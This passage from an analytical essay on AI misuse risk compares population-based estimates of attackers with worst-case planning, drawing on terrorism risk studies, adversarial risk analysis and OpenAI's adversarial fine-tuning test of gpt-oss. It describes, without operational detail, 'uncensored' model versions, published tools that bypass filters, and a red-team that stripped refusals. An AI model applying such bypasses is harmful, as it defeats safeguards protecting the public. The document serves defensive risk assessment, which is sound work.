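In the last row, offenders move to a tool with weaker safeguards, and the ban slightly increases the harm from extortion groups. An analyst should therefore estimate, for each type of offender, how good the best available alternative is and what share would use it.

The share of each type of actor also needs updating after each round of bans. Suppose a population contains 100 casual actors and 100 committed ones, and any ban stops 60% of the casual actors and 10% of the committed ones it hits. If everyone else returns, the first round stops 35% of the population, the second 25% of those left, and the third 18%. The bans become less effective even though no individual has learned anything or become more determined. A company that sees its bans losing effect should check whether its casual actors have already left before concluding that actors have found a new way around the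 bans.

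## When the worst case should still govern

There are four main arguments for planning around the worst-case adversary even with a population estimate. A rare attack may do most of the harm, experts may share their methods with everyone else, attackers may adapt to the defense, and a company can't reverse some decisions.

### Rare attacks that do most of the harm

Suppose 10,000 actors each have a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage in a year, and one other actor has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion. The 10,000 actors add $1 million of expected harm, and the single actor adds $10 million. A company that studied only typical actors would miss 91% of the expected harm.

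This is a reason to include the rare actor in the model rather than abandon the model. The harder problem is that the 1% is a guess, so the model is least reliable about the actor who could do the most harm. If the true chance is 0.1%, the rare actor adds no more harm than everyone else combined. The company could not tell which rate is right from ten years of records, because the chance of seeing no such attack in that time is 90% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. It could check its estimate for the other 10,000 within a year, since they should succeed about 100 times.

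An average can also hide the difference between a steady loss and a ruinous one. A company might absorb $10 million of damage every year but not survive a single loss of $1 billion, and nothing can make up for an epidemic that kills millions. For harm this severe, setting a separate limit is reasonable instead of relying on the average.

### Experts who share their methods

A population model usually gives each type of actor a fixed level of skill. But skilled actors sell or give away their tools, so an average user may soon have the best published method without understanding how it works. This already happens with open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) notes that, for many such models, people have published "uncensored" versions that no longer refuse harmful requests.

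Not every package is useful. Researchers studying forums found little sign that "Dark AI" chatbots helped novices, although the attack frameworks that spread in autumn 2026 seem to work much better. Publishing a tool also makes it easier for defenders to find. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls an attack scalable if reaching more victims adds little to its cost, and points out that such attacks are hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract competing criminals.

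An AI provider can obtain a published tool and fix the weakness it exploits, so the value of a safeguard depends on how fast the provider responds:

Share of harm prevented = share prevented when no tool works × share of the time when no tool works

Suppose a filter prevents 95% of the harm from novices until someone publishes a tool that bypasses it, on average 60 days after the last fix. All the novices then adopt the tool at once. The filter prevents 63% of the harm overall if the provider takes 30 days to fix it, and 88% if the provider takes five days. A model with fixed skill levels would give 95%, and a pass-or-fail test against an expert would give zero. A provider should therefore test its safeguards against novices who have the best published tool, and measure how long its own fixes take. It will take longer to find tools that are sold privately to a few customers.

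### Attackers who adapt

Terrorism researchers argued about adaptation long before AI companies had to consider it. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents. Its experts assigned a probability to each step of an attack, including the terrorists' choices.

In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council called this a fundamental problem. Analysts can treat an earthquake as a random event, but terrorists watch the defenses and look for weaknesses. For a problem this complex, the committee wrote, the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also said that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack. The committee found mathematical errors and advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had fixed it. It still considered probability theory suited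 to the task, but objected to relying only on experts' guesses about what terrorists would choose. It proposed calculating those choices from the terrorists' goals instead.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks. They multiplied the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, and considered the result a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack, a storm or a machine failure, depends on what the analyst knows at the time. They accepted that terrorists may adapt, and suggested game theory as one of several additional tools.

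Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacker therefore always chooses the third, so the experts' ranking is wrong once the attacker has learned it.

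Another example doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the defender's analysis. An attacker can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defense. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The best choice depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if B will work, and switch to A if it won't. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

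| Defense | Attacker cannot investigate B | Attacker can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| Defend heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Defend lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who assumes that the attacker knows no more than the defender would defend only against B. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities that the attacker might be acting on, then choosing the defense whose highest expected loss is smallest. Here that means defending against both, which has a highest expected loss of 144,000 rather than 180,000. This is a milder form of worst-case analysis because it prepares for the worst plausible set of probabilities.

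In their last example, the defender has records of more than 2,000 past attacks, but doesn't know that two kinds of attacker carried them out:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 11% |
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with B, but A looks more dangerous overall because elite attackers nearly always chose A and ordinary ones usually chose B. If the defender strengthened its defenses against A, elite attackers might switch to B and succeed more often than before. Brown and Cox use the example to criticize the formula that Ezell and colleagues defended. It equally supports dividing attackers into types, because an analyst with separate figures for each type would not mistake A for the greater danger.

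Adaptation also has limits. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that it is "seldom cost-free", and that models are useful in practice if they allow for attackers' limited knowledge and the cost of switching. Warnings and takedowns have caused some offenders to move elsewhere and others to stop. An estimate is unreliable if it ignores adaptation or assumes that every attacker will instantly find the next weakness.

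### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a middle way between assigning fixed probabilities to attacks and assuming an all-knowing enemy. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes it as a response to the problems of conventional risk analysis, which can't represent an opponent's strategic thinking, and of game theory, which usually assumes that the two sides know far more about each other than they do.

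*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) explains the method. The analyst looks at the decision from the attacker's side, but treats the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs as uncertain. For each defense d, a computer draws possible values for these unknowns, works out which attack the simulated attacker would choose, and repeats this many times. The results give the probability of each attack:

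p(a | d) = share of draws in which the attacker chooses attack a against defense d

Expected harm from d = sum over attacks a of p(a | d) × harm from a against d

The probability of an attack is now an output, as the National Research Council wanted, and it changes when the defense changes.

Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. The outcome may be uncertain even when both sides' choices are known. The defender may not know what the attacker wants or believes. The defender may not know how the attacker makes decisions. An analyst might give equal chances to an attacker who reasons like a game theorist, one who ignores what the defender might do, and one who anticipates the defender but assumes the defender doesn't anticipate the attacker. These three attackers can serve as types in a population model.

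In Brown and Cox's example with two plans, an analyst using this method would estimate the chance that the attacker can investigate B. Defending against both plans is better if that chance is above 62.5%, and concentrating on B is better if it is lower. An analyst following the most cautious rule would defend against both even if the chance were only 5%, which would result in about 55,000 more expected deaths than concentrating on B.

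When the attacker sees the defense before acting, the method gives the same answer as a security game with several types of attacker. Its main contribution in that case is a procedure for working out the types and their probabilities. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure takes significant effort. The result still depends on the analyst's judgment, so the simulation will omit any type of attacker that nobody thought of.

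### Releasing a model that cannot be recalled

A company that hosts its own model can correct a bad estimate by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but it can't do this after publishing the model's weights (its parameters). Suppose a model adds $10 million of harm a month. Withdrawing a hosted model after two months would limit the harm to $20 million, while an open-weight model used for three years would cause $360 million. Past misuse is also a poor guide to misuse over those three years, because tools and computing may become cheaper and bring in new actors.

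OpenAI ran a worst-case test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Earlier developers had commonly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates give little information about what happens after someone removes the refusals. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

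Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacking team with expertise in machine learning, specialized data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, another of its models, which it had rated below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The hacking version never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as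 gpt-oss, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The researchers gave their imagined attacker OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and acknowledged that a better effort might have drawn more capability out of the model. The findings apply to a 2025 model and 2025 methods, so they don't show that a later, more capable model would be safe to release.

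OpenAI's High level for biology covers help that would let novices create known threats. The test therefore measured what a novice could do with a model that experts had already modified, which is the right thing to measure if skilled actors share their work.

Information about real actors still helps us interpret the results. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-resourced group searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

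Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also miss a gradual rise in danger. If each release were 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger would double after 15 releases, although no single increase looked important. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the total risk as well as the increase. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests that developers also specify the attacker before testing, as medical researchers specify how they will analyze a trial before it starts. This would make it harder for developers to switch to a weaker attacker after seeing a worrying result.

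### Why the worst case is a poor default

Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* explains the problem with applying worst-case reasoning to everything. No observation can prove that a defense was unnecessary, even though one successful attack can show that existing defenses were insufficient. Herley used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because an attack may not have happened yet.

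New evidence can therefore justify adding safeguards but never removing them. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. For 100 accounts, this could mean memorizing as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. People have to ignore some of the advice, and they can't use the worst-case argument to decide which part.

AI testing has a similar asymmetry. Machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes improving claims of security through counterexamples, as scientists do with theories. Counterexamples work for a claim that a safeguard is sufficient. For a claim that a safeguard is necessary, Herley recommends making it testable by stating when the safeguard should make a visible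 difference. A company might predict that an identity check will reduce confirmed fraud by 20% within six months, and drop the check if it doesn't.

Modeling the actual population of misuse actors works least well for catastrophes. As Herley notes, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Similarly, a company can't wait for an epidemic to find out whether it needed its biology filter. Herley accepts that neglecting any defense may be too risky for very valuable targets.

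For ordinary crime, there are good reasons to expect that most possible attacks never happen. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. Herley's paper on scale adds that attackers also have to find suitable victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts. To reach that rate, the criminal must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among suitable victims as among everyone else.

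The ability to write a convincing message may therefore change little by itself. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing complaints in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another organization counted a sharp drop in phishing attacks after March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away website addresses. Access to addresses may have limited phishing more than the ability to write did.

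Cheaper attacks weaken this argument. If AI agents cut the cost of each attempt by 90%, the criminal could profit from one success in 200 attempts, and would need a sign only 50 times as common among suitable victims as among others. Herley says the traditional worst-case model would apply again if attacks cost nothing or the gain were infinite. Neither condition holds, but analysts should regularly recheck any attack they dismissed as too expensive.

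### A rule for each decision

A population estimate should decide when no single success would be catastrophic and the company can correct a mistake quickly. If either condition fails, the worst case should set a limit that every option has to meet, and the population estimate can then help choose among the remaining options:

Choose the lowest (expected harm + cost) among options that keep the harm from the strongest plausible attacker below the limit

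A "plausible" attacker should mean one with a stated budget, skills and time. Without these bounds, there may be no option that qualifies. If none qualifies even with reasonable bounds, the company should delay or restrict the product instead of raising the limit until one does.

Designers can plan for the worst case alone when the number of attackers would not change their choice. This is often true in cryptography. Herley notes that most of the cost of a provably secure method is upfront, so little is wasted if the method is stronger than necessary.

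| Decision | What should govern | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which suspicious accounts to investigate first | Population estimate | Staff time is limited, and the company can change the order at any time |
| Which filters, bans and delays to use against fraud | Population estimate | Each success does limited harm, and results appear quickly |
| How to encrypt customers' data | Worst case | Strong protection is available at a reasonable cost |
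| How to protect secret model weights from theft | Worst case, up to a stated level of attacker | One successful theft is enough, and nobody can reverse it |
| Whether to publish model weights | Both, with the worst case first | The company can't recall the model, but needs to know how much harm the release would add |
| Which safeguards to use against mass-casualty weapons on a hosted model | Both | One success could be catastrophic, but several combinations of safeguards may meet the limit |
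| Whom to admit to trusted access | Both | Most applicants are legitimate, but one hijacked account could expose the most dangerous capabilities |

A company can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse, for example by hosting a new model for several months before publishing the weights. It could use the misuse it finds during that time to improve its population estimate. It would still need the worst-case test, because the most careful actors might avoid a monitored service and wait for a version they can run privately.
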